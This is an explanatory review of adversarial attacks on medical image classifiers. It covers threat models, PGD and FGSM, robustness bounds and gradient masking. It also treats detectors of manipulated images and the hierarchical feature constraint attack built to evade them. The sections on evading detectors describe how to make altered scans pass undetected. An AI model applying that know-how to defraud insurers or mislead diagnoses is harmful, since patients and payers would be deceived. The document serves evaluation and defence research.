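# Worst-case robustness evaluation of clinical machine learning under attack

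## What worst-case robustness means and how it is measured

A worst-case robustness evaluation measures how badly a machine-learning model can fail when someone deliberately alters its input within stated limits. In medicine the input may be an X-ray, a photograph of a mole, a heart tracing, a list of billing codes or a typed question. Developers normally test a clinical model by counting its errors on cases that were not in its training data. This gives a fair idea of how the model will do on similar cases from similar patients, but almost no idea of how it will do on adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make the model err, without changing the correct answer.

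In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (*Science*, 2019), Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues trace the first formal description of adversarial examples to 2004, when researchers studied how spammers got messages past spam filters. They write that researchers have since found adversarial examples for essentially every type of model examined, including plain logistic regression.

### Why anyone would attack a clinical model

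The motive for attacking a clinical model is mostly money. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues describe this motive in the United States in a 2018 preprint, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. The country spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, and one estimate they cite put medical fraud as high as $272 billion in 2011. Insurers pay according to the diagnostic codes that doctors submit, and some doctors "upcode" by submitting codes for something more expensive than what they did. Insurers respond with automated fraud detectors and demands for proof. The preprint predicted that insurers would eventually want an algorithm to confirm certain diagnoses before they paid. Anyone who could manipulate the algorithm's output could then influence the payment.

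One of its examples is based on a real dermatologist in Florida who received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than three thousand unnecessary procedures. Suppose the insurer had required a melanoma classifier to confirm each case. The simplest fraud would be to submit a picture of someone else's melanoma. But skin photographs, retinal images and X-rays are often about as individual as fingerprints, so an insurer could compare each new picture with the patient's earlier ones and with everything else in its files. An adversarial example would pass that check because it still shows the right patient's mole.

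Insurers and drug companies can also have incentives to manipulate inputs. An insurer obliged to cover surgery for confirmed diabetic eye disease could add noise to mildly positive images so that it pays for fewer operations. A company running a drug trial could do the same to scans taken after treatment. Some of the behaviour is hard to call fraud. The *Science* article describes advice on the website of the Endocrine Society, a professional body, not to bill for "metabolic syndrome" in patients with obesity, since insurers tend to reject that combination, and to bill for the component diseases instead. A doctor who follows this advice submits only accurate codes, but chooses the ones more likely to be paid.

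This is good evidence that people have a motive to attack these systems, but not that they have done so. Finlayson and colleagues reported that, as of March 2019, nobody had found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care, only cruder kinds of gaming.

The preprint did show that the attacks work. It tested them on three classifiers built on ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network already trained on everyday photographs. One classifier looked for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, one for a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one for melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. The first attack made a faint change across the whole test image, computed with a method called PGD (explained below). It moved no pixel by more than 0.02, which is about five grey levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The second attack added a visible patch, like a sticker.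 Each attack had two versions, one prepared on the target model itself and one on a separately trained model. As a control, a patch cut from an ordinary medical image was pasted in instead.

| Images given to the model | Retina | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, prepared on another model | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| PGD, prepared on the model itself | 0% | 0% | 0% |
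| Ordinary patch (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial patch, prepared on another model | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.37% |
| Adversarial patch, prepared on the model itself | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |

The attack made the models misclassify every image, with an average confidence of 100% in the wrong answers. Their 0% accuracy on a yes-or-no question was far worse than guessing. In the control, covering part of the image also reduced accuracy, but by much less than a computed patch of the same size.

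Finlayson and colleagues prepared the attack they call "black-box" on another model with the same architecture as the target. The term means that the attacker knows nothing of the target's internals, but an attacker who knows the architecture has partial knowledge, which many would call grey-box. The 37.9% on skin images is therefore not the figure for a complete outsider.

### The threat model and the worst case

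Any figure for a model's robustness needs a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes to the input. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, argues that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. For example, an attacker with no limits can replace a healthy chest X-ray with a diseased one, and the model would be right to change its answer.

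The perturbation set S contains every altered version of an input that the threat model allows. For images, researchers usually let every pixel change by at most a perturbation budget ε. This is a bound on the ℓ∞ norm, the largest single change. For billing codes, a limit on the number of changed entries makes more sense. For a sticker on a camera lens, the set covers every pattern that fits on the sticker.

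With S fixed, the quantity to measure has a short definition, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of the field:

worst-case risk = E [ max over δ in S of L( f(x + δ), y ) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. We add an alteration δ to a patient's image x, run the model f on the result, and score its error against the correct answer y with a loss L, which grows as the answer gets worse. We then search all the alterations in S for the one that makes the loss largest. The E means that we average this largest loss over all patients. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same definition for medical imaging.

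If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, robust accuracy is one minus the worst-case risk. It is the share of test cases that the model gets right under every permitted alteration. Because leaving a case unaltered is always permitted, robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy.

The choice of S depends on two judgements that mathematics does not settle. The first is that nothing in S changes the correct answer. This is easy to accept for a photograph of a dog, but harder for medical images. Dong and colleagues point out that the region that matters for diagnosis often covers only a few pixels, and specialists disagree about the diagnosis even on unaltered images. The second judgement is that S resembles what a real attacker could do. Carlini and colleagues concede that small pixelwise changes are a poor match for real threats, but hold that a model that fails against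 them will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings. That seems right if the attacker can edit the image file, but it is less obvious if the attacker is a technician who can only tilt the camera.

Robust accuracy also combines errors that serve attackers with opposite goals. A dermatologist paid per excision benefits when benign moles are classified as malignant, while an insurer benefits when malignant moles are classified as benign. Assessing the risk of a particular fraud therefore requires separate figures for healthy and diseased cases.

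### Other things people call robustness

*Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) lists more than a dozen senses of "robustness" in biomedical work. Three are easy to confuse with worst-case robustness. In an invented example, a chest X-ray model scores 90% on its home hospital's test set. Its average performance under noise is 88%, measured by adding random scanner noise to every image. Its worst-subgroup performance is 78%, the score for patients over 80, which is the lowest of any age group. Its performance under natural distribution shift is 82%, measured at another hospital with different machines and patients.

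All these figures are averages over images that nobody has altered to fool the model. Even the subgroup figure is an average within each group of patients, with the maximum then taken across groups. Worst-case risk takes the maximum separately for each patient, over alterations of that patient's own image, and then averages across patients. A model could therefore have all the figures above and still have a robust accuracy of zero. The classifiers of Finlayson and colleagues scored around 90% on clean images and classified none correctly under attack.

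Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018) provided early medical evidence in *Generalizability vs. Robustness* that noise and attacks affect networks differently. They tested three networks that classify skin lesions and three that outline structures in brain MRI scans. Each network received clean images, images with random noise typical of the scanner or camera, and adversarial images, with the noisy and adversarial images matched for visual similarity to the originals. On clean brain scans, two of the networks, UNet and DenseNet, had nearly equal overlap scores of 0.862 and 0.861 (1 would be a perfect outline). Noise lowered these scores to 0.759 and 0.848 respectively, while attacks lowered them to 0.453 and 0.667.

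Those last two figures are averages over several attacks, so they overstate accuracy against an attacker who chooses the most effective one. In the same paper's skin results, Inception V4 averaged 63% accuracy over all attacks but reached only 41% to 45% against the most effective type.

### Why small changes add up

The gap between the effects of noise and of an attack is easy to calculate for a linear model. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) makes this argument, but the numbers here are illustrative.

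In a simple example, a model takes greyscale images of 224 by 224 pixels (50,176 pixels), with values from 0 to 1. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results to get a score. A logistic curve turns the score into a predicted risk, with a score of 0 meaning 50%. The attacker may change each pixel by one grey level, 1/255, which nobody would notice.

The weights determine the worst alteration, which brightens every pixel with a positive weight and darkens every pixel with a negative weight. Each change raises the score by 0.01/255, or about 0.00004. Together, the 50,176 changes raise it by ε‖w‖₁, the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1/255 × 501.76 ≈ 1.97. A patient with a predicted risk of about 12% has a score of about −1.97, so the alteration raises the score to about 0 and the predicted risk to about 50%.

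If a coin toss decides each pixel's direction instead, most of the changes cancel out. The score typically moves by 0.01/255 times the square root of 50,176, or about 0.009, which shifts the patient's predicted risk from 12% to 12.1% or 11.9%. This effect is 224 times smaller than the worst case, with the same budget and the same pixels. The gap widens with resolution. Doubling the image's width and height while keeping weights of the same size quadruples the worst-case effect but only doubles the random one.

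Adding noise to the test images therefore cannot replace an attack. Training with noise does not help much either. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with random noise at the full budget on every pixel, it misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise.

Researchers disagree about whether worst-case figures are useful when there is no attacker. Carlini and colleagues think they are, because a system that fails once in a billion inputs has a more than 99.9% chance of passing a million random tests, whereas a determined search may find the failure. Xian and colleagues object that the inputs found this way may not resemble anything a hospital will meet, and they would rather test for likely problems such as typing errors and scanner artefacts. Both have a point. High robust accuracy rules out accidental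 failures within S as well as successful attacks, but low robust accuracy shows little about accidents. In the toy model, coin tosses would produce the worst pattern only once in 2^50,176 tries.

### From one step to many: FGSM and PGD

Neural networks are not linear, so nobody can find the worst alteration directly from the weights. But an attacker with access to the model can compute the gradient, which shows for every pixel whether a slight brightening would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. This takes little computation and uses the same procedure that computes gradients for training.

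The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, treats the network as if it were linear around the image in question. It looks only at the sign of each pixel's gradient and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

altered image = x + ε · sign( gradient of the loss at x )

For logistic regression, this step gives exactly the worst case. It raised such a model's error rate at telling handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by up to a quarter of the pixel range. For a deep network, the step is only a guess at the worst case, because the gradient gives the slope at the starting point and the slope may change direction by the end of a full-sized step.

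Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes smaller steps and looks again after each one:

next image = project( current image + α · sign( gradient at the current image ) )

The attacker starts at x or, better, at a random point within the budget around it. They compute the gradient there and move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. They then move any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to the limit, which is called projection. The attacker repeats this for a set number of steps, and may then start over from another random point and keep the best result. Take a pixel with an original value of 120, a budget of 5 grey levels and a step of 2. If the gradient stays positive, the pixel goes to 122, then 124, then 126, which the projection cuts back to 125. If the gradient changes sign partway through because other pixels have changed, the pixel reverses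 direction, which is not possible with FGSM.

Mądry and colleagues tested how close PGD gets to the true maximum loss by restarting it 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different alterations but with very similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They tested networks for handwritten digits and small colour photographs, and acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist. PGD's strength also depends on its settings. Carlini and colleagues advise that an attack may need hundreds of steps, and that a tester should double the number and check that nothing changes. Finlayson and colleagues ran only 20 steps, which was enough for the three medical models because accuracy was already at zero. If accuracy had stopped at 30%, the short run would have been a serious objection.

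### Bounds from above and below

A successful attack proves that a harmful alteration of that image exists, and anyone can check it. When an attack fails, either no harmful alteration exists or the search missed one, and the result looks the same in both cases.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, state formally that the error measured under a particular attack is a biased estimate of worst-case risk, because it can be lower than that risk but never higher. Adding test cases makes ordinary test error, which is unbiased, a more precise estimate of the true error, but it does not remove the bias in error measured under attack. A hospital that ran a weak attack on a million images would get a very precise estimate of the error under that attack, which could still be well below the worst-case risk.

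An evaluator who tested the skin classifier in the table above with only the transfer attack, which was prepared on another model, might have reported a robust accuracy of 37.9%. Attacking the classifier directly with the same budget showed that its robust accuracy on those images is 0%. Accuracy under any attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a stronger attack can only lower that bound.

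Combining attacks lowers the estimated robust accuracy further, provided that the tester counts image by image. Suppose a model correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 test images. Attack A breaks 500 of them, leaving 400, for an estimated robust accuracy of 40%. Attack B breaks 450, leaving 450, for an estimate of 45%. If a paper reports the attacks separately, its worst result will be 40%. But only 330 images are broken by both attacks, so together the attacks break 620. The remaining 280 images survive both, so robust accuracy is at most 28%.

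Carlini and colleagues recommend this way of counting, though they note that in practice the strongest single attack often comes close to the combined figure. *AutoAttack*, a widely used package of four attacks, counts this way. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which describes the package, justifies the method on the grounds that attacks with similar success rates may succeed on different images, and that an attack that fails badly on one model may work well on another.

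A lower bound on robust accuracy requires certificates. A certificate is a proof that no alteration within a given size changes the model's output on a particular image, usually obtained by calculating a limit on how far the output can move. If the tester can certify 100 of the 1,000 images, and the model's answers on those 100 are all correct, then robust accuracy is at least 10%. The true figure lies between 10% and 28%, because nobody knows whether the model is robust on the 180 images that survived two attacks but have no certificate.

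In the linear example, the bounds coincide. FGSM shifts the score by 1.97, which is the most that any alteration within the budget can shift it, so every image whose score is further than that from the threshold is certified without extra computation. The bounds rarely coincide for deep networks. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports a case where they do, for a classifier of handwritten digits with a budget of a tenth of the pixel range. The paper reports adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and certificates for all the rest, so the classifier's robust accuracy on the test images is exactly 95.62%.

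Even an exact figure covers only the alterations in S and the images in the test set. Carlini and colleagues stress that a proof about one set of images proves nothing about the next patient's images. Applying the result to future patients requires the ordinary statistical assumption that their images resemble those in the test set.

### What the attacker knows, and what the defender does about it

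A white-box attacker knows all of the model's internals, a black-box attacker knows none of them, and a grey-box attacker knows some, perhaps the architecture or the training data. The reason to test against white-box attackers is Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a replaceable key is public. This assumption is fairly realistic in medicine because, as Finlayson and colleagues observe, most successful image classifiers start from one of a few public networks. Robustness against a white-box attacker also implies robustness against less informed attackers under the same limits, but not the other way around.

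An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. If a hospital puts a noise filter in front of its classifier, an adaptive attacker looks for alterations that survive the filter. Standard attacks with standard settings are not adaptive, however strong they were against earlier models. Adaptive attacks are easy to design badly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks on them. They concluded that designing such attacks cannot be automated, which limits what testing with any standard package can prove. Detectors of manipulated medical images have failed in the same way.

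Gradient masking is the most common reason a weak defence scores well. If a developer rounds a model's output to yes or no, the loss no longer responds to small changes in the input, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD stays at its starting point. The harmful changes still exist, and an attacker can find them by preparing the attack on a similar model without the rounding. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on some form of this effect. They broke six completely and one partly. They also list signs of gradient masking that a reader can look for in a published evaluation: one-step attacks that beat many-step ones, black-box attacks that beat white-box ones, random search that finds adversarial examples PGD missed, or an attack that falls short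 of 100% success even with no limit on the changes.

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples generated during training, so that it learns to answer them correctly. In terms of the formula above, the developer adjusts the model to make the worst-case risk small while an attack keeps searching for the maximum. Mądry and colleagues used PGD for the search and reached 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. This modest figure held up when Athalye and colleagues measured 47% with their own attacks. Uesato and colleagues, however, reduced the accuracy of another defence to zero, after it had scored 75% in their rerun of its original test on larger photographs. Adversarial training usually loses some accuracy on ordinary images, which in a clinic means wrong answers for patients whom nobody was attacking. Carlini and colleagues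 allow that any such loss may be unacceptable where attacks are very improbable and an error under attack would do little harm.

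## Detectors of manipulated medical images and the attack designed to evade them

A detector avoids the loss of accuracy that comes with adversarial training because it leaves the diagnostic model unchanged. It gives each incoming image a suspicion score, and the hospital has a person check those with high scores. Researchers usually rate a detector by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered image scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100%, and random guessing gives 50%.

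Detectors of manipulated medical images appeared to work very well at first. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) reported detection AUCs above 98% against every attack they tried, a result they called surprising.

### Why ordinary attacks are easy to spot

They attacked ResNet-50 models for the three tasks that Finlayson and colleagues had used: diabetic eye disease, collapsed lung and melanoma. Their four attacks were FGSM, PGD, the basic iterative method (BIM) and the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW). BIM is PGD without the random starting point. CW takes the same kind of small steps, but its objective is the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest score of any other. When each pixel could change by at most one grey level, BIM, PGD and CW all cut accuracy from around 90% to below 0.5%. According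 to the paper, attacks on everyday photographs often need more than eight grey levels. The comparison is a little unfair, because the figure for photographs comes from attacks that had to produce one particular wrong answer, while any wrong answer counted as success in the medical attacks.

The detectors use features instead of pixels. A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers called features. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and the model computes its diagnosis from the features of the penultimate layer. One detector, kernel density, measures how densely an image's late-layer features are surrounded by those of training images from the class the model predicted. Another, local intrinsic dimensionality, measures in every layer how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from the image's features. A third is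 a classifier trained on the late-layer features of genuine and altered images.

Kernel density scored above 99% in every test, and the trained classifier scored at least 98.6%. The headline figure describes these two detectors. Local intrinsic dimensionality scored only 78.4% against FGSM on chest X-rays and 64.8% on skin images, where the test set had only 107 images.

Ma and colleagues also trained a detector on one attack and tested it on the others, where it scored 100% on all three kinds of image. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in this experiment they trained and tested on the same patients' images, so the detector had already seen every genuine image in the test.

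The proposed explanation for the high scores has two parts. First, the features of a medical image are simple and activate only a small area of the network's internal map, so even a small distortion stands out. Second, attacks on medical images shifted the network's attention from the lesion to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, whereas in a photograph of a cat the attention moved from the ear to the face.

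The attacks described so far were optimized only to cause a wrong diagnosis, and nothing in their loss rewarded keeping the features normal. Ma and colleagues recognized this gap and predicted that attacks built for medical images might fool both the model and the detector.

### Hiding among normal features

In *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, Yao, He and colleagues (2020) built an attack designed to evade detectors of manipulated medical images. They first worked out why ordinary attacks are so easy to detect.

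In a two-class model, the final layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the penultimate features. Suppose the attacker wants the model to answer "class 1". The slope of the attacker's loss with respect to feature number i is then

slope = (1 − p₁)(wᵢ₀ − wᵢ₁)

where p₁ is the probability that the model currently gives to class 1, and the two w's are the weights that connect the feature to each class. The weights are fixed, and 1 − p₁ is never negative, so the slope never changes sign. If the weights are 0.2 and 0.5, for example, every step of the attack pushes that feature up. BIM and PGD look only at the sign of each pixel's gradient, so they go on taking full-sized steps long after the diagnosis has flipped. After a hundred steps in the same direction, the features are somewhere no genuine image goes.

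The features of medical models are especially easy to inflate. An attack designed only to inflate the features of one late layer, and limited to changes of one grey level, raised their average from 0.375 to 2.048 on retinal photographs. The same attack raised the average from 0.190 to 0.264 on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small everyday photographs.

But an attacker who can push features that far can also push them somewhere inconspicuous. The method of Yao and colleagues, the hierarchical feature constraint or HFC, does this in three stages. The attacker first runs genuine training images of the target class through the model and records the features in each layer. Next, they fit a Gaussian mixture to each layer's features. This describes the features as a set of overlapping clouds, each with a centre μ and a spread Σ. Finally, at each step of the attack, they find the cloud that best matches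 the altered image in each layer, and add a penalty for being far from its centre:

total loss = diagnosis loss + sum over layers of (λ/2)(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is the layer's features and λ is the weight of the penalty. The expression after λ/2 is the squared distance from the cloud's centre, measured in units of the cloud's spread. If a feature in the cloud averages 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 5 is four standard deviations out and adds 16 to the squared distance, but with a standard deviation of 2 the same value adds only 1. The attacker minimises the whole sum, so a healthy X-ray altered to pass as pneumonia ends up with features in every layer much like those of an ordinary pneumonia X-ray.

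Yao and colleagues started with 3,663 retinal photographs, with or without diabetic eye disease, and 5,863 chest X-rays, with or without pneumonia. They trained the diagnostic models on 80% of the images and discarded those in the other 20% that the models got wrong. They then trained the detectors on 70% of what was left, using ordinary attacks. That leaves roughly 220 retinal photographs and 320 X-rays for the test. The attack budget was ε = 1/256, about one grey level.

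The table gives results for BIM on ResNet-50, before and after adding the penalty. "Caught" is the share of altered images the detector flags if the hospital accepts false alarms on 10% of genuine images.

| Detector | Retina, AUC | Retina, caught | Chest, AUC | Chest, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 99.0% → 74.2% | 96.8% → 20.5% | 100% → 73.1% | 100% → 6.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.6% → 6.4% | 99.5% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
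| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 99.8% → 78.3% | 100% → 40.6% | 100% → 48.6% | 100% → 1.8% |
| Support vector machine | 99.5% → 28.6% | 99.1% → 0% | 100% → 16.7% | 100% → 6.9% |
| Neural network | 100% → 60.0% | 100% → 12.8% | 100% → 31.8% | 100% → 0.7% |
| Bayesian uncertainty | 58.9% → 37.4% | 9.1% → 0% | 49.9% → 26.1% | 19.2% → 0% |

The attack still changed the diagnosis in 99.5% of the retinal photographs and 90.9% of the chest X-rays. The "caught" columns matter more to a hospital than the AUCs, which can understate how badly a detector fails. The detector with an AUC of 74.2% misses four attacks in five and also sets aside a tenth of all genuine images.

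The Mahalanobis detector performed worst because its score is calculated in almost the same way as the attacker's penalty. The score measures how far an image's features are from the average of the training images, in units of their spread. For chest X-rays, the 2020 paper used a single cluster, so the score and the penalty are nearly identical. The other detectors measure something different, and for most of them performance dropped less.

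*Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the work, specifies that the attacker knows the diagnostic model completely but nothing about the detector, so these AUCs are not the worst case either. An attack aimed specifically at the kernel density detector cut its AUC on retinal photographs to 51.6%, compared with 74.2% for HFC, but left the neural-network detector's AUC at 95.0%. HFC is valuable to an attacker who does not know which detector is in use.

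Its advantage over some rival attacks is harder to judge. In both papers, all five AUCs for one rival on retinal photographs are identical to those for a different rival on chest X-rays, which looks like a copying error.

### What an AUC below 50% means

An AUC of 6.4% is much worse than guessing. It means that in about 94 of 100 random pairs of a genuine and an altered image, the detector scores the altered image as more typical, and so less suspicious, than the genuine one.

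This counterintuitive result follows from how distance works when there are many features. In a hypothetical layer with 2,048 independent features, each feature adds about 1 to a genuine image's squared distance from the centre, so genuine images score about 2,048, give or take 64. Hardly any genuine image is average in every respect. The attack keeps pulling its image towards the centre, and if the score drops to 1,500, the image is more "normal" than any genuine image the hospital will ever see.

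A defender could exploit this by reversing the detector's scores, which for this particular attack turns an AUC of 6.4% into 93.6% and 0% into 100%. But the reversed detector would miss the ordinary attack, where its AUC would be 0.4%. It would be better to flag images that are either too far from the centre or too close to it, which would probably catch both attacks as published.

The attacker can easily respond, however, by changing the penalty so that it pulls the features towards a typical distance from the centre instead of towards the centre itself. This exchange is hypothetical, and a budget of one grey level may be too small to reach the right distance in every layer. Still, it shows why a very low AUC should not reassure the defender, since the attacker can move the detector's score a long way and choose where to stop.

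### Less knowledge and more dimensions

The attack becomes less reliable when the attacker knows only the diagnostic model's architecture. Yao and colleagues simulated this by training substitute models on the same training data, using them to create the altered images, and testing those images on the real model. They also raised the budget to 4/256. On retinal photographs with ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis detector's AUC still fell from 100% to 9.1%, but the altered images changed the diagnosis only 68.2% of the time, compared with 83.2% without the penalty.

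On chest X-rays, the same detector fell only from 95.4% to 85.9%, and kernel density from 92.6% to 89.4%. The 2020 paper's table on this scenario covered only retinal photographs, which made the attack look stronger than it was. The result also depends on the network. With VGG-16, an older architecture, the Mahalanobis detector on chest X-rays fell from 89.2% to 8.6%. The attacker in this scenario is also still well informed, because they have the victim's training data.

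The 2023 paper also tested the attack on three-dimensional images, using 1,486 CT scans of brain haemorrhages from a partner hospital and a model that classifies the cause into one of four categories. Five detectors each scored 100% against all four ordinary attacks. With the penalty added, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0% every time, and kernel density scored between 50.8% and 61.5%. The support vector machine scored highest, at 66.5% to 77.9%. The attacks changed the model's diagnosis in every case, although only about 75 scans remained for the test.

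Yao and colleagues found the 3D model easier to fool than the 2D ones, and suspected this was because it takes more inputs. A scan has nearly 2.2 million values, while a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has about 197,000. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly argued that many tiny changes add up. Halving the scan's resolution in each direction made the model noticeably more robust, which supports the idea. However, the 2D and 3D models also used different networks and covered different diseases. The difference in robustness was also clearest when the attack could change each value by at most a fiftieth of a grey level, which is too small a change for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store.

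The penalty lowered the Mahalanobis detector's AUC from 100% to 0% on chest X-rays, but only from 91.4% to 82.7% on the everyday photographs of CIFAR-10. The attack's budget was eight times larger on CIFAR-10.

### Medical Aegis

Three of the same researchers, Yao, He and Zhou (2021), then proposed a defence in *Medical Aegis*. They noticed that attacks can change features much more easily in deep layers than in shallow ones. With a budget of 4/256, an attack could raise the average feature value by 481% in the penultimate layer but by only 7% in the first block. An attacker who makes the deep features look normal may therefore leave traces in the shallow ones.

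The defence has two parts. The first, called Cushion, compresses each image as a JPEG, which removes some of the fine detail that attacks rely on. At a stronger setting than the final one, compression cut the 481% to 54%. The second part, called Shield, is a detector that reads features from shallow and deep layers together. Its developers applied adversarial training to the detector instead of the diagnostic model, using an attacker who kept trying to raise the detector's "genuine" score with a budget that grew from 1/256 to 16/256.

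JPEG compression rounds numbers off, so it also hides the gradient. A tester who ignored this would be measuring gradient masking. Yao and colleagues handled this with the backward pass differentiable approximation from Athalye and colleagues. The attacker compresses the image when running the model but computes the gradient as if compression changed nothing. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough for the attack to follow.

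They also ran their own adaptive attacks, with a budget of 16/256 and 100 steps. Against HFC, Shield alone kept an AUC of at least 96.8% on both image types and both architectures. Against a white-box attack that directly targeted its score, it kept 90.2% to 92.0%. With Cushion added, the full system scored at least 98.7% against every adaptive attack. Another experiment supports the argument about shallow layers. Against the white-box attack, a version of Shield using only one shallow layer scored 99.9%, while a version using only the deepest layer scored 41.9%.

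This evaluation is much more serious than that of the earlier detectors, but some of the results are odd. The developers made a second version of the white-box attack that took smaller steps towards the end, and they describe it as stronger. Against Shield, it was weaker in all four combinations of image type and architecture. Since the refinement made the attack worse, the original attack may not have been close to its best.

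The full system's lowest score on retinal photographs, 92.3%, came from an ordinary CW attack made without knowledge of the defence. That attack limited the overall size of the change rather than the change to each pixel, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Yao and colleagues guess that Shield may have overfitted to the attacks used in its training, which seems likely.

All these figures come from the defence's developers. In their 2023 paper, they tested HFC against the same six older detectors as before, but not against Medical Aegis. A failed attempt by an independent team to break the defence would be better evidence than any AUC in the original paper.

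### The record in general image recognition

The main reason to want that kind of evidence is the history of defences for ordinary photographs. Athalye and colleagues broke seven of these defences in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more in 2020. The developers of all thirteen had run adaptive tests, as the developers of Medical Aegis did.

Detectors have no better record. Yao and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Carlini and Wagner, *Adversarial examples are not easily detected*, which showed how to bypass ten detectors. Yao and colleagues also compared their own attack with two from this literature, one aimed at the kernel density detector and the other at the local intrinsic dimensionality detector. Both attacks were public by 2018, before Ma and colleagues reported in 2019 how well these two detectors worked on medical images.

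Researchers responded in part by standardising tests. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, so that developers cannot weaken the test by tuning it badly. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with a loss based on the gaps between class scores. The third looks for the smallest change that crosses the model's decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, so it can expose gradient masking that the other three would miss. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), researchers have tested AutoAttack on more than 50 models, and it is the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust image classifiers.

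AutoAttack is the wrong test for a detector, however, because it is designed only to change the model's answer, not to make the altered image look normal. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites earlier criticism that AutoAttack's images are easy to detect, so a detector that catches them all may still miss images designed to evade it. Adding HFC to AutoAttack is not straightforward, because the HFC penalty disrupts the automatic step sizes in AutoAttack's version of PGD, according to the 2023 paper.

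New medical detectors are still published with the older kind of evidence. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, add a little random noise to each image and compare the model's output before and after. The output barely changes for a genuine image but tends to move back towards the true class for an altered one. Across three architectures and three kinds of image (chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs), the method detected 94.8% of altered images on average, with false alarms on 3.0% of genuine ones.

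Those averages cover four standard attacks, FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool, none of which is designed to survive the noise. An adaptive attacker would average the gradient over many random draws of noise to find an alteration that works under most of them, as Athalye and colleagues did against randomised defences. Research on everyday photographs has started to include such tests. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026), a paper on another new detector, reports results for an attack that takes the detector into account.

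False alarms would be a problem even if the 94.8% held up. If 10 of 10,000 images were altered, the detector would catch nine or ten of them and raise about 300 false alarms, so roughly 97% of the images it flagged would be unaltered.

### Adversarial training on medical images

Adversarial training has withstood stronger attacks much better, though its accuracy starts lower. Dong and colleagues compared five versions on retinal photographs, sorted into four grades of diabetic eye disease, and skin images, sorted into three classes of lesion. The table shows accuracy for their largest network, a Wide-ResNet, with a budget of 8/255.

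| Training | Retina, unaltered | Retina, PGD | Retina, AutoAttack | Skin, unaltered | Skin, PGD | Skin, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.7% | 0% | 0% | 69.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard, with PGD | 57.9% | 45.7% | 41.5% | 62.4% | 35.5% | 31.8% |
| TRADES | 58.5% | 46.0% | 42.8% | 63.1% | 35.9% | 32.3% |
| MART | 56.6% | 44.7% | 40.3% | 61.8% | 37.6% | 33.8% |
| MPAdvT | 59.2% | 47.1% | 43.7% | 63.7% | 37.3% | 34.0% |
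| HAT | 61.2% | 47.3% | 43.9% | 65.2% | 38.4% | 34.7% |

TRADES, MART and HAT were developed for everyday photographs, while MPAdvT was designed for medical models. The gap between the PGD and AutoAttack columns matters more than the choice of method. These models score 3 to 5 percentage points lower on AutoAttack, the harder standard test, than on PGD, the attack used in training. The detectors above lost up to 100 points of AUC when the attack changed.

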